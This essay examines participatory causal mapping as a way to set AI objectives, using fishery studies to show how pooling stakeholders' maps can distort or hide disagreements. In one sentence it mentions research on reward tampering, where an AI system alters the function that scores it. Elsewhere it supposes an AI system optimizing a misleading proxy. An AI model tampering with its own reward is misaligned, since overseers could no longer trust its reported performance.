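# Participatory Causal Modeling as a Way to Specify AI Objectives

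## What a causal map is and why it might help set an AI's goals

Participatory causal modeling is a family of methods in which the people affected by a decision draw a diagram of causes and effects before anyone chooses what to do. Fishery managers, river planners and public health departments use these methods when no single expert understands the whole system and the people concerned disagree. Some researchers have proposed using them to decide what an AI system should aim at. An AI system's *objective* is whatever its makers build or train it to achieve, such as predicting a quantity, maximising a score or following a set of written principles.

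Objectives of this kind depend on beliefs about causes, which the person setting the objective rarely writes down. Suppose a health service asks an AI system to reduce hospital visits. The service presumably wants healthier patients and believes that healthier patients visit less. The number of visits is then a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. But visits also fall when appointments become harder to get, so a lower count doesn't necessarily mean that patients are healthier.

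*Extending the Machine Learning Abstraction Boundary* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) gives the everyday example of a job-seeker whose goal depends on why she thinks nobody will hire her. She may decide to move to another city or to enrol in college, and if her theory is wrong, she may move for nothing. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) discusses a hospital algorithm that used past spending as a measure of medical need. It traces the algorithm's racial bias to an unstated belief that sicker patients will always have spent more. It proposes stating such beliefs openly so that *stakeholders*, the people or groups who are affected by a decision or take part in making it, can correct them.

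### The types of map

A *causal map* is a diagram of factors with arrows between them, where each arrow stands for a claim that one factor affects another. For example, a small causal map of a town with heavy traffic could connect journey time, road spending and road capacity with three arrows: long car journeys lead the council to spend on roads, the spending adds capacity, and the extra capacity shortens journeys.

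A *causal loop diagram* adds a plus or a minus to each arrow. A plus means that the two factors move in the same direction, other things equal, and a minus means that they move in opposite directions. The purpose is to show *feedback loops*, chains of causes that return to their starting point. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, drew such a diagram of the Irish transport system and explains how to tell what a loop does: change one factor, follow the change from arrow to arrow, and see which way the factor moves when the chain comes back to it. If it moves further in the same direction, the loop is *reinforcing*. If it moves back, the loop is *balancing*. (A shortcut is to count the minus signs, since an odd number always makes a balancing loop.) The town has at least three loops:

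- **More roads, balancing:** travel time → (+) road spending → (+) road capacity → (−) travel time.
- **More driving, balancing:** travel time → (−) appeal of driving → (+) traffic → (+) travel time.
- **Sprawl, reinforcing:** road capacity → (+) sprawl → (+) length of trips → (+) travel time → (+) road spending → (+) road capacity.

A council that considers only the road-building loop will expect a new road to solve congestion. But the road tends to ease congestion only for a while. As the OECD's *Climate Mitigation in Intermediary Cities* describes, driving becomes more attractive, so people buy cars and drive more, and the traffic returns. Transport researchers call this effect induced demand. The sprawl loop works more slowly. Faster roads let people accept a longer drive to get a bigger house, and The Geography of Transport Systems' *Vicious Circle of Congestion* describes how this leads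 to more and longer trips and eventually to more congestion.

Causal loop diagrams mark a delayed effect with two short lines across the arrow. Delays matter because a council that measures success one year after the road opens will record the shorter journeys but miss the later effects.

Where modellers want numbers, they turn to a *stock-and-flow diagram*. A stock is something that accumulates, and flows are the rates that fill or drain it. The cars that residents own are a stock; purchases flow in and scrapped cars flow out. If C₀ is the number of cars at the start, b the rate of buying and r the rate of scrapping, then the number at time t is

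C(t) = C₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (b(s) − r(s)) ds.

If the town starts with 20,000 cars, and 2,000 are bought and 1,500 scrapped each year, it has 22,000 after four years. Once every flow has an equation, a computer can simulate the whole system over time to show what the assumptions imply. Writing those equations takes a lot of work, and many groups stop at the loop diagram.

A *fuzzy cognitive map* requires less information. Each arrow has a weight from −1 to +1, which *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Adigun, Panda and Kosko, 2026) defines as the degree to which one factor causes the other. A weight of zero means there is no arrow. Without any traffic data, a resident might give the arrow from road capacity to travel time a weight of −0.6 and the arrow from road capacity to sprawl a weight of +0.3. The weights have no units, so *Seven methods for mapping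 systems* (Barbrook-Johnson and Penn, 2023) calls the method "semi-quantitative" and describes it as especially suited to work with participants. Analysts can use the weights to average and simulate the maps.

The last type is the *directed acyclic graph*, a causal map with no loops. Most formal work on causation uses it, including Bayesian belief networks, which attach probabilities to the factors. The town's loops fit into such a graph only if the modeller draws each factor once per period, so that traffic in 2026 affects road spending in 2027, which affects traffic in 2030. Combining several people's graphs can also create loops. If one resident draws an arrow from road building to traffic and another draws one from traffic to road building, the combined graph has a loop even though neither drawing does. Fuzzy cognitive maps avoid this problem because, as Adigun and colleagues point out,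 an average of them is always another fuzzy cognitive map. This is a strong practical reason to allow loops when combining many people's maps into one.

### Ends, means and where people differ

The arrows in a causal map do not by themselves show which factors matter to people. The map must also distinguish *ends*, which people value for their own sake, from *means*, which they value only for the effects they expect. Residents of the town want the road only because it would shorten their journeys, and they may want shorter journeys for the extra hour at home. A facilitator can find the ends by asking "why do you want that?" until the answer no longer mentions a further effect.

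Practitioners of system dynamics, the field that produced loop diagrams and stock-and-flow diagrams, ask participants to draw a graph over time showing the trend they hope for and the trend they fear. Choosing what to put on the vertical axis already means choosing goals, and Martin and colleagues use the example of a bank to show how contestable that choice is. The graph could track borrowers' credit scores, their financial well-being, or the bank's profits. They also warn against choosing a variable just because someone already collects data on it, which is how many proxies come about.

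People can disagree about whether one thing causes another, how strong or likely the effect is, and how much each outcome matters. One planner may deny that roads cause sprawl, while two others agree that they do but differ on how much. A single fuzzy weight can blur the difference between strength and likelihood, because someone who is certain of a slight effect and someone who sees a small chance of a large one might both write 0.1.

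An invented example shows why it helps to keep beliefs and values separate. A council proposes a ring road, and three residents care only about its effect on high street traffic. Each resident rates the effect they expect, from −1 (much less traffic) to +1 (much more), and the value they place on more traffic, also from −1 to +1. Multiplying the two numbers gives each resident's verdict on the road.

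| Resident | Expected effect on high-street traffic | Value of more traffic there | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, whose children walk to school | −0.5 | −1 | +0.5, in favour |
| Ben, who owns a shop | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5, in favour |
| Carla, who lives above the bakery | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5, against |

Ana and Ben vote the same way for incompatible reasons, so one of them will regret the vote whatever happens to traffic. Ana and Carla want the same thing but vote differently because they disagree about what will happen to traffic. A good traffic forecast could settle their dispute, but it wouldn't settle the one between Ben and Carla, who already agree on the forecast and want different things.

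An AI system that learned only from the three votes would group Ana and Ben together. If it later had to set the traffic lights, it could not tell from the votes whether to send more or fewer cars down the high street. The best reason for wanting causal maps is that votes, ratings and stated preferences between options all mix what people believe with what they value, so an objective built from them does too.

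Maps may also expose what an objective leaves out. Martin and colleagues built a simple stock-and-flow model of a lender and simulated twenty years, changing the lender's policy at year ten. The lender either halved the credit score it required or gave borrowers with low scores longer to repay. Its profits rose by practically the same amount under both policies, so the goal of maximising profit would have given an AI system no basis for choosing between them.

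Borrowers fared differently under the two policies. The model contained two groups, one with a 0.8 probability of repaying and the other with 0.6, and both started with an average score of 550. Longer loans raised both groups' scores, especially the weaker group's. Under the lower threshold, the gap between the groups widened. The paper describes this as a harm to the weaker group, but the curves nearly match those for no policy change, so it seems fairer to say that the lower threshold did not fix an existing problem. The numbers are the team's assumptions, but the model still shows that two policies can do equally well on the objective and differ on something that the people affected would have mentioned.

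### Two routes to one map

One way to combine a group's differing views into a single map is to have people draw maps separately, then have an analyst compute a *pooled map* from them using an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's judgments into one collective judgment. The simplest rule for fuzzy cognitive maps is to average the weights. This method keeps every individual drawing, so anyone can check later who believed what. However, the participants never have to explain themselves to each other, and whoever picks the rule decides how much an arrow drawn by only a minority counts.

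The other approach is for the group to argue its way to a single map. In *group model building*, participants build one map or simulation together in facilitated workshops. *Community-based system dynamics* goes further and trains the community to make and use such models itself. Arguing can reveal misunderstandings that averaging would not. But the most confident speaker may also end up drawing most of the arrows, and the finished map won't show this.

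Some projects mix the two. *Integrating problem structuring methods with formal design theory* (2024) reports on groundwater policy in Tunisia, where researchers mapped each stakeholder's view, merged the maps, keeping every concept anyone had mentioned, and took the result to a workshop. Reactions were mostly favourable, and small farmers, whose views had sometimes differed from the others', found common ground with them. The researchers merged the maps because there was no open conflict yet and they wanted to concentrate on similarities. That was sensible for a workshop, but it limits what the case can teach about setting AI objectives, because open conflicts are the hard part of that task.

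### Origins, and the step to AI

The methods began with the political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose *Structure of decision* (1976) presented cognitive maps as a way to capture a decision maker's stated beliefs about a problem. Coders broke documents into claims of the form "this increases that" and joined the claims into a graph that ran from policy options to the things the decision maker valued. They could then check whether a government had acted in line with its own beliefs. In 1986 the engineer Bart Kosko created fuzzy cognitive maps by replacing the plus and minus signs on the links with weights. Later researchers moved from political elites to ordinary people. *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps Of Local People Impacted By Dam Construction*, for instance, uses the method to find out what people want while a dam is being built and afterward.

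System dynamics developed separately. Jay Forrester, who had worked on control systems and aircraft simulators, created it in the 1950s to explain why companies' inventories and orders swung so wildly. He concluded that managers ignored the feedback from their own decisions. When he later modeled cities, critics objected that the model contained his team's assumptions and nothing from people who lived in the places it described. According to Martin and colleagues, that criticism led to group model building. Critics of AI systems now make much the same complaint about the people who choose the systems' objectives.

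Using these methods to set AI objectives is still mostly a proposal. Neither of the two 2020 papers reports a trial with stakeholders, and Martin and colleagues leave open how a company with customers all over the world could run such a process. Causal diagrams themselves are common in AI research. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists uses that include studying reward tampering, in which an AI system alters the function that scores it. But this is formal work by specialists and does not involve workshops with the people affected.

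The nearest precedent comes from ecology. In *Fuzzy cognitive mapping as a tool to define management objectives*, Hobbs, Ludsin and colleagues (2002) encoded expert knowledge of an ecosystem in a fuzzy cognitive map, because a validated quantitative model would often require too much time and data. They used the map's predictions to help define goals for ecological rehabilitation. Goal-setting is also a regular part of participatory modeling in general. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) lists it as one of the seven components of the process, but notes that few stakeholders take part in all seven.

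Much of the evidence on whether such maps are accurate, or change what people do, comes from fisheries, public health and water planning. It applies only partly to AI, because a fishery manager can ignore an arrow they distrust, while an AI system optimising an objective taken from the same map will act on that arrow every time unless someone notices and changes the objective.

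## Averaging five groups' maps of the summer flounder fishery

Summer flounder is a flatfish that commercial boats and recreational anglers catch along the US mid-Atlantic coast. For *Modeling the integration of stakeholder knowledge in social-ecological decision-making* (2012), Steven Gray and colleagues asked 35 people from five groups with a stake in the fishery, including harvesters and environmentalists, to draw fuzzy cognitive maps of it. Some people drew together, so there were 27 maps, which the researchers then averaged. The groups disagreed about a basic question, what happens to fishing when there are more fish, so the study can show what averaging does to a disagreement.

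### From drawings to a pooled map

The participants named 124 factors in their own words, which the researchers merged into 27. They then coded each map as a matrix with one row and one column per factor, where the number in row i and column j is the weight of the arrow from factor i to factor j. Because all the matrices have the same rows and columns, an analyst can average them cell by cell.

Gray and colleagues used equal weights regardless of expertise. An analyst who does this still has to choose whether to weight maps equally or groups equally. Çelik, Özesmi and Akdoğan, in *Participatory Ecosystem Management Planning at Tuzla Lake (Turkey) Using Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping*, added together 44 maps of a salt lake and its surroundings. Villagers and local decision-makers had drawn 34 of them, and officials and staff of non-government organisations the other 10. Counting every map once gives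 the local people 77% of the weight, while counting the two groups equally would give them 50%. The local people concentrated on their livelihoods and the officials on conservation, so the choice affects how much the pooled map emphasises each.

### Running the map

To get a prediction from a map, the analyst gives each factor a starting value, usually between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present), and updates all the values together, again and again. Panda and Kosko (2025), in *Controlled Causal Hallucinations Can Estimate Phantom Nodes in Multiexpert Mixtures*, write the update as

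Cⱼ(t+1) = f( Σᵢ Cᵢ(t) · eᵢⱼ ),

where Cᵢ(t) is the value of factor i at step t and eᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from i to j. So a factor's next value depends on the present values of its causes, each multiplied by the weight of its arrow. The function f squashes the total back into the permitted range, because otherwise a reinforcing loop could push the values up without limit. A common choice is the logistic curve, f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−λx)), an S-shaped curve whose steepness depends on λ.

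The analyst repeats the update until the values stop changing, though some maps cycle indefinitely instead. The settled values are the baseline. To explore the effects of a change, such as an increase in fish, the analyst runs the map again with that factor held high at every step, whatever its incoming arrows imply, and notes which other factors end up above or below their baseline.

The steps in a run do not stand for months or years. *How to Combine Models* (Schuerkamp, Giabbanelli and colleagues, 2023) explains that a run can compare interventions but can't predict a specific percentage or when an effect will occur.

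### A bigger map, but a less complex one

The pooled flounder map had 117 links, while the group averages ranged from about 22 to 41. This sounds like a large gain in knowledge, but an arrow that a single person draws stays in the average, however faint, unless an opposite arrow cancels it exactly. Adding maps will therefore nearly always add links, whether or not the new ones are correct. (Gray and colleagues did not test the pooled map against the real fishery, which later studies of other fish stocks tried to do.)

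The pooled map scored 0.17 on the study's complexity index, worse than the individual maps' average of 0.33. The index is the number of *receivers* (outcomes, which have arrows coming in but none going out) divided by the number of *transmitters* (outside drivers, which only have arrows going out). A low score means that a map shows many drivers leading to few outcomes.

This index is sensitive to small changes. One receiver and six transmitters would give a ratio of 0.17, and a second receiver would double it. In a pooled map, a factor such as income also stops being a receiver as soon as one person draws an arrow out of it. In *Cognitive Maps of Complex Systems Show Hierarchical Structure and Scale-Free Properties*, Özesmi and Tan calculated the same ratio for twelve pooled maps. Their results ranged from 0 for car dealerships to 15 for factory management, with a median of 0.36. The flounder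 score is somewhat low but not unusual, and I would not conclude from it that pooling made the map worse. It does suggest that looking for factors without outgoing arrows is a poor way to find people's ends in a pooled map.

Most groups expected more fish to lead to more fishing. The environmental groups expected less fishing, because a larger stock would come with better data and tighter catch limits. Both views are plausible, but they concern different causal links, since most groups were describing how people who fish respond to a larger stock and the environmental groups were describing how regulators respond.

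### Averaging maps is not averaging predictions

An invented example with two groups and three factors shows how pooling affects a dispute like this. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example leaves out the squashing function, so the effect of a chain is the product of its weights, and the effects of separate chains add up.

The harvesters draw one arrow, from fish stock to fishing, with a weight of +0.8. The environmentalists draw one arrow from stock to catch limits (+0.5) and another from catch limits to fishing (−0.8), so the effect of stock on fishing in their map is 0.5 × −0.8 = −0.4. The average of the two maps' predictions is +0.2.

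If we average the maps instead of the predictions and count a missing arrow as zero, every weight halves, because only one group drew each arrow. The direct arrow becomes +0.4, and the other two become +0.25 and −0.4. The pooled map gives 0.4 + (0.25 × −0.4) = +0.3, which is closer to the harvesters' view than the average prediction was.

The harvesters' argument has one arrow and the environmentalists' has two, so averaging halves the first argument once and the second one twice. If a share p of the maps contains a chain of k arrows, and no other map contains any of them, the chain keeps pᵏ of its strength in the pooled map, compared with p in an average of predictions. The environmental groups' reasoning in the flounder study, from fish to data to limits to fishing, has three arrows. If only one of the five groups drew any of these arrows, 1/125 of the chain's effect would remain, compared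 with 1/5 in an average of predictions. Other groups probably drew some of the same arrows, so the real loss would be smaller, but pooling the maps always puts people with a long explanation that few others share at a disadvantage.

There is still a good argument for averaging maps. Suppose scientists know that warmer water drives the fish north, and harvesters know that local owners sell their boats when the fish move north. Neither group's map connects warm water to the loss of boats, so an average of their predictions won't either, but the pooled map does. Panda and Kosko also expect a mixture of maps to approach the behaviour of the real system as the number of experts grows, provided the experts are similar enough. That condition is reasonable for people who make random errors about the same thing, but much less so for five groups chosen because they see the fishery differently.

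### What a missing arrow means

The example counted a missing arrow as zero, as Panda and Kosko do when they fill the gaps in each expert's matrix. Schuerkamp and colleagues describe a different default, in which the analyst averages each weight only over the maps that contain the arrow. They also consider stricter rules, such as keeping an arrow only if more than half of the maps contain it. The same two drawings then give four different answers:

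| Way of combining the two groups' views | Effect of more fish on fishing |
|---|---|
| Average the two predictions | +0.2 |
| Average the maps, counting missing arrows as zero | +0.3 |
| Average each arrow over the maps that contain it | +0.4 |
| Keep only the arrows in more than half of the maps | 0 |

The majority rule gives zero because no arrow appears in both maps. The resulting map has no effect of the stock on fishing, even though both groups think there is one.

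Which rule is best depends partly on what people mean when they leave an arrow out. They may believe that there is no effect, or that the effect runs through another factor, but probably most often they have never thought about it. According to Özesmi and Özesmi's *Ecological Models Based on People's Knowledge* (2004), which draws on six studies, people took 40 to 90 minutes to draw a map and included about 23 factors and 37 connections on average. Twenty-three factors allow 506 arrows, and hardly anyone can have considered and rejected the other 469 in that time. At Tuzla Lake, the average map had about 25 factors and the pooled map had 204, so most of a person's missing arrows involved factors that the person had never mentioned.

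Counting blanks as zero treats them as beliefs that there is no effect, which weakens anything that only a few people know. Ignoring blanks can give one person's mistake too much weight. Schuerkamp and colleagues give the example of one participant in three who wrongly believes that exercise makes people eat so much more that it cancels the benefit. Their default rule ignores blanks, so that belief enters the pooled map at full strength. Counting blanks as zero would cut it to a third. No formula can determine whether a rare belief is correct, but a facilitator could ask participants what they meant by leaving out the few arrows that change the result.

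### Opposite signs

Sometimes people do disagree about the same arrow. If half of the maps give the arrow from stock to fishing a weight of +0.8 and the other half give it −0.8, the average is zero, which means no link, though everyone who drew a map believes there is one. Çelik and colleagues note that adding maps together cancels connections with opposite signs and strengthens those with the same sign.

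Anyone who sees only the pooled map can't tell this zero from one where nobody drew an arrow. An easy fix is to publish how many people drew each arrow and how far apart their weights were. The most contested arrows would then stand out instead of disappearing in the average.

### Who merges the factors

Someone has to decide which words mean the same thing before the maps can be averaged. Gray and colleagues had to merge some terms, since two people who write "fish numbers" and "stock size" would otherwise share no arrows. But reducing 124 factors to 27 takes many decisions, and some of them can change what the map implies.

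Suppose one participant writes "commercial catch", another writes "recreational catch", and the analyst merges both into "fishing". The pooled map can no longer represent a dispute over who gets the fish, and any arrow between the two catches is lost. Merging can also create a causal chain that nobody drew. If one person thinks that tighter limits reduce the commercial catch, and another thinks that the recreational catch supports hotels, the merged map implies that limits on commercial boats hurt hotels.

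Merging factors also affects a map's density. With 117 links among 27 factors, the flounder map used about 16% of the cells in its matrix. Of Özesmi and Tan's twelve pooled maps, the smallest, with 32 factors, was the densest at about 11%, while the largest, with 253 factors, used about 2%. A pooled map may be dense because participants saw many connections, or only because the analyst merged many factors. If two analysts merged the same list separately, they could at least see how much their choices affected the result.

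### Are the simulated results artefacts?

A more serious objection is that a simulation's results may come from the squashing function rather than from what the participants drew. Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2024), in *A revised cognitive mapping methodology for modeling and simulation*, ran a map of predators, prey and grass with two common squashing functions. The values settled at the same point from any starting values with the logistic curve, but rose and fell in cycles with the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1. The paper concludes that changing the function produces a different model, even if the map stays the same.

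The complaint about starting values does not apply to the flounder study, where the researchers held a factor high throughout the run. But even with a factor held high, the choice of squashing function can reverse a prediction. In an invented map, more fish increase fishing directly (+0.3) but also lead to tighter limits (+0.8), which reduce fishing (−0.6). Without a squashing function, the total effect is 0.3 − 0.48 = −0.18, so more fish mean less fishing. With the hyperbolic tangent, holding the stock at 1 also reduces fishing, from 0 to about −0.10. With the logistic curve and λ = 1, it raises fishing from 0.45 to 0.47.

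The logistic curve reverses the result because its slope is never more than a quarter when λ = 1. Each factor along a chain therefore passes on at most a quarter of the change it receives, and the path through limits goes through the curve one more time than the direct path. Like averaging, the curve weakens the effect of explanations with more steps. In the flounder study, the simulation still showed the drop in fishing that the environmental groups predicted, but it might not have if their argument had been weaker.

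Moschoyiannis, Elia and colleagues (2016) met this problem when working on the Humber region in England. *A Web-based Tool for Identifying Strategic Intervention Points in Complex Systems* describes a one-day workshop in which 13 people from industry, local government and non-government organisations drew a single map of the move to a bio-based economy. The team ran the map with a linear function and with an S-shaped one, and trusted only the factors that ranked high or low under both. They found that the choice of function often affected the output more than changes to the map did.

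The team used only the structure of the map. Its software looks for the smallest sets of factors from which someone could, in principle, control all the others. To find such a set, it marks as many arrows as possible, with at most one marked arrow leaving each factor and at most one entering it. The levers are the factors that no marked arrow enters. In the flounder example, the software could mark the arrows from stock to limits and from limits to fishing, which leaves the stock as the only lever.

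This avoids the squashing function, but the method ignores the signs and sizes of the weights, so it can identify a variable to change without showing whether to raise or lower it. It would treat the harvesters' arrow from stock to fishing the same way if they had given it a minus sign. That may be enough for a workshop deciding where to look first, but an AI objective must specify the direction of change.

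### What an AI objective would inherit

Of these studies, the Turkish dam project comes closest to reading an objective off a pooled map. In *Fuzzy Cognitive Maps Of Local People Impacted By Dam Construction*, the researcher pooled 13 maps drawn by 26 people and simulated policies to see which most increased "people's welfare". Roads, jobs, schools and advance payment for lost property had the largest effects. But the researcher had put welfare in the middle of every sheet and asked what would raise or lower it, so the villagers were identifying ways to reach an objective already chosen for them.

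In the simulation, each further policy also added less to welfare. This could reflect the villagers' beliefs, but it could just as well be an artefact of the logistic curve, which flattens out for any large input. An AI system that used this map to allocate a resettlement budget might stop funding policies where the curve levels off, even if no villager thought a new school mattered less once there was a road.

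Suppose a fishery agency wants an AI system to keep the flounder stock healthy and needs a proxy because counting fish is expensive. The pooled map in the invented example shows a positive effect of stock on fishing, so the amount of fishing looks like a reasonable choice. It may be if the harvesters are right, but if the environmentalists are right, more fishing is a sign that the stock has shrunk and the limits have loosened, and the system would be rewarding the decline it was supposed to prevent. Neither the +0.3 nor an average prediction of +0.2 would reveal this danger.

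The agency would do better to keep the groups' maps separate and test each proposed objective on all of them. Here that would give +0.8 and −0.4. The agency would see from the difference in sign that it shouldn't use fishing as a proxy until someone had checked how regulators respond to a growing stock.

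## Testing pooled maps against scientists' models of fish stocks

Gray and colleagues didn't compare the pooled flounder map with the real fishery, so their study can't show whether averaging makes maps more accurate. Averaging often improves estimates of single numbers. In 1906 Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of an ox's weight, and their average was within a pound of the right answer. In *A long road to shared understanding*, Arlinghaus, Gray and colleagues describe how they came to ask whether this "wisdom of crowds" extends to causal maps. Arlinghaus's group had collected over 200 maps from German anglers in 2010 for a different project and then shelved them. Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2020) used these maps as the data for *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*.

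### The pike study

The 218 participants belonged to angling clubs in north-western Germany: 135 ordinary anglers, 52 club managers and 31 fisheries managers, who look after the clubs' waters. Each drew a fuzzy cognitive map of what affects the northern pike, a predatory fish that anglers prize. Seventeen fishery scientists drew maps too, and the average of their maps served as the reference.

Aminpour Mohammadabadi's dissertation, *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems* (2020), reprints the study and explains how the team scored each map. They removed every arrow weaker than 0.33, then divided the number of arrows left in both the map and the reference by the number left in at least one of them. The mixed crowd's map scored about 70%, and the maps of the three separate groups scored between 53% and 63%. Random maps that the team built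 from the same range of weights scored about 30%.

The team also ran 10,000 simulations in which they changed randomly chosen factors, and the crowd's predictions were on average the closest to the scientists'. Taken separately, anglers gave too much importance to fishing pressure, and both kinds of manager gave too much to habitat.

### One average or two

To combine the 218 maps into the crowd's map, the team first averaged the maps within each of three groups, then took the median of the three group averages for every arrow. They compared this method with other ways of pooling, using a score that combines errors in the map's structure and in its simulated behaviour. A score of 1 would be a perfect match with the scientists.

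| How the team pooled the 218 maps | Score |
|---|---|
| One average over everybody | 0.36 |
| Average within groups, then a plain average of the groups | 0.56 |
| Average within groups, then a weighted average (fisheries managers 0.6, club managers 0.3, anglers 0.1) | 0.59 |
| Average within groups, then the geometric mean (the cube root of the three weights multiplied together) | 0.62 |
| Average within groups, then the median | 0.65 |

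Most of the improvement came from giving the three groups equal weight. Giving the best-trained group six times the weight of the anglers added only another 0.03. The team compared the rules on the same data, so the small gap between the geometric mean and the median is a weak reason to prefer the median elsewhere.

An invented example shows why averaging within groups first can help. Suppose the scientists give the arrow from fishing pressure to the pike population a weight of −0.4. The anglers average −0.8, the club managers −0.5 and the fisheries managers −0.3. Anglers make up 62% of the crowd, so averaging everyone together gives −0.66. The mean of the three group averages is −0.53 and their median is −0.5, both closer to the scientists' weight.

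Errors cancel within a group when some people guess too high and others too low, but an error that most anglers share remains however many take part. Averaging in two levels counts their shared view as one opinion out of three, and the median also isn't affected by how extreme that view is. If the anglers had said −1, the median would still be −0.5.

### Why more people made the map worse

The team also drew random samples of different sizes from the 218 people. As the samples grew, the error fell and then rose with one overall average, but kept falling with the two-level method. Aminpour and colleagues attribute the rise to social influence. They argue that anglers learn from each other, so adding more of them amplifies what they have in common and crowds out specialised knowledge. But the team had no data on who had influenced whom.

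Shared bias explains why a large crowd stays wrong, but doesn't fully explain why the crowd gets worse as it grows. Anglers make up about 62% of a random sample whether it contains 20 people or 200, so their bias should pull the average equally far in both. The treatment of missing arrows probably matters too. The team averaged each arrow only over the people who drew it, so one person's mistake could enter the map at full strength. Larger crowds collect more of these mistakes. If one person in 50 draws a particular mistaken arrow, a sample of 10 people has an 18% chance of containing it and a sample of 200 has a 98% chance.

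The median and the geometric mean, the two best rules in the table, both remove an arrow that only one group drew, because the other two groups contribute zeros. The drawback is that they remove knowledge unique to one group as well as its mistakes. If only the fisheries managers had known that cormorants eat young pike, the median would have deleted the arrow between them.

The pooling method also affects how much credit diversity deserves. The 70% result comes from comparing a crowd pooled in two levels with groups pooled in one. When the team pooled the whole crowd with a single average, the crowd's error in simulated behaviour was 94% of the largest group error in the comparison. Including all three groups evidently did little to improve the predictions until the team also changed how it combined the groups.

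### Blind ratings of striped bass maps

Aminpour Mohammadabadi's dissertation also reports an experiment about striped bass, a coastal fish, in Massachusetts. The researchers picked 100 people at random from each of two contact lists, one of licensed fishers and one of fisheries managers. Of these 200 people, 32 completed maps online: 13 recreational fishers, 11 commercial fishers and 8 managers. Everyone had to include five factors, such as water temperature and the bass population, but could add others.

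The researchers pooled the maps in the same two levels. Eight fisheries experts then rated the crowd's map and the three group maps without knowing who had made them. They used a seven-point scale to judge five parts of each map's structure and its predictions in six scenarios, such as warmer water or more poaching. The percentages below are average ratings converted from that scale, not shares of correct arrows.

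| Map | Structure | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 65% | 75% |
| Fisheries managers | 55% | 50% |
| Recreational fishers | 48% | 39% |
| Commercial fishers | 43% | 39% |

The experts also looked for factors that a map wrongly included or left out. These errors amounted to 20% of the crowd's map and between 32% and 55% of the group maps.

Blind rating is a strength because it kept the experts from favouring the managers' map out of professional sympathy. But the crowd's map drew on 32 people, while the group maps drew on 8 to 13, and only the crowd's map was made by taking a median, which removes stray arrows and factors. A fairer test would split the recreational fishers at random into three subgroups and pool their maps in two levels as well. If their map improved as much, the filtering would explain the improvement.

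*The Diversity Bonus in Pooling Local Knowledge About Complex Problems* (Aminpour, Gray and colleagues, 2021), the published version, adds simulations. The team generated virtual groups from the participants' maps and compared them with an ecosystem-based model of the fishery. The more diverse groups again did better. This tests the result against something other than expert ratings, although the virtual fishers' beliefs were all assembled from those of the 32 real ones.

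### How many people, and which ones?

Jones, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder diversity matters*, studied how many people such a crowd needs. In the survey they used, 210 anglers and fishing guides in South Florida rated the quality of bonefish fishing from 1 to 5 at seven dates between 1975 and 2015. The respondents drew no causal maps, so the study covers their estimates of a trend rather than their beliefs about its causes.

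Random subsets of 66 people came within about 3% of the full crowd's average, and subsets of 20 within about 7%. Subsets of 66 also did better than 77% of the groups whose members shared an age bracket, experience level or type of use. The paper concludes that small crowds can be as effective as large ones if they are diverse enough.

Jones and colleagues treated the full crowd's average as the truth, which is a problem because the average of a random sample approaches the crowd's average as the sample grows, whether or not the crowd is right. The recreational anglers had one of the lowest errors, but they made up 82% of the crowd and so largely set their own benchmark.

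Jones and colleagues note that the crowd's overall trend matches other records, including tournament catches. But those records show an improvement between 2010 and 2015 that only the younger and less experienced respondents noticed. The least experienced group had the highest error, about 18%, even though they were right about the improvement. A method that scores people by their distance from the majority will penalise a minority that notices a change first.

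The survey provides a stronger argument for diversity for old events. People could rate only the years in which they had fished, so a random subset of 20 had a 64% chance of including anyone who could rate 1975. Anyone choosing a small panel should therefore list the kinds of experience it needs and recruit for each.

### Do different groups think differently?

Pooling maps by group makes sense only if group membership helps predict what people believe. Aminpour, Schwermer and Gray (2021), in *Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders?*, tested this with 33 people involved in the German cod fishery in the western Baltic. They came from five groups: fishers, tourism representatives, non-government organisations, managers and policymakers, and scientists. Each person drew a map freely in an interview, and the researchers calculated the distance between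 every pair of maps.

In all five groups, members' maps were on average closer to each other than to maps from other groups, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. The evidence that members think alike was weak for fishers and managers. In simulated samples, the mix of groups and the diversity of maps had a correlation of 0.74. But the researchers generated each simulated person from the maps of that person's group, so any difference between the real groups carried over into the simulation.

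Aminpour and colleagues also discuss a contrary 2017 study by Stier and colleagues, which found that experts' views of a marine food web varied regardless of their type of expertise. Aminpour's group suggests that the standard list of factors in that study hid real differences. If so, the pike study may have the same problem, since it also gave everyone a standard list. Participants could add factors on blank cards, but the final maps used only 19 factors in total.

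The cod study did not test whether diverse groups perform better. Research in other fields gives mixed answers. *The Diversity Gap*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, reports that diversity sometimes improves a group's knowledge but often makes no difference, and can even harm it. The fishery results are encouraging, but they don't justify assuming that a more varied panel will be more accurate.

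### What agreement with scientists can show

The pike reference map was itself made from pooled opinions. Aminpour and colleagues acknowledge that it may not represent the best available science, but argue that its flaws affect every map in the comparison equally. That would be true only if everyone were equally likely to share the scientists' mistakes. German anglers must pass a 30-hour course to get a licence, and 85% of the fisheries managers had also taken a week-long management course, compared with 7% of ordinary anglers. Some of the agreement with scientists may come from having learned the same things, including any errors.

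The team hopes that pooled maps can help where scientific data are scarce, but they tested the method with trained people and a well-studied fish, which limits how far the result generalizes. A new AI system may have neither trained users nor an established account of its effects. Its developers could still check a pooled map's measurable predictions, and perhaps give more weight to people whose earlier predictions came true.

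### Values have no reference map

All these tests concern beliefs about causes. Scientists can be right or wrong about whether fishing pressure reduces pike, but no group of experts can supply the correct answer to how much a day's fishing is worth compared with a larger pike population. Schuerkamp and colleagues make a similar distinction. In their account, pooling aims to reduce error when a true answer exists, but when people's contributions express preferences, there is no error to measure and the pooling rule has to meet standards such as fairness.

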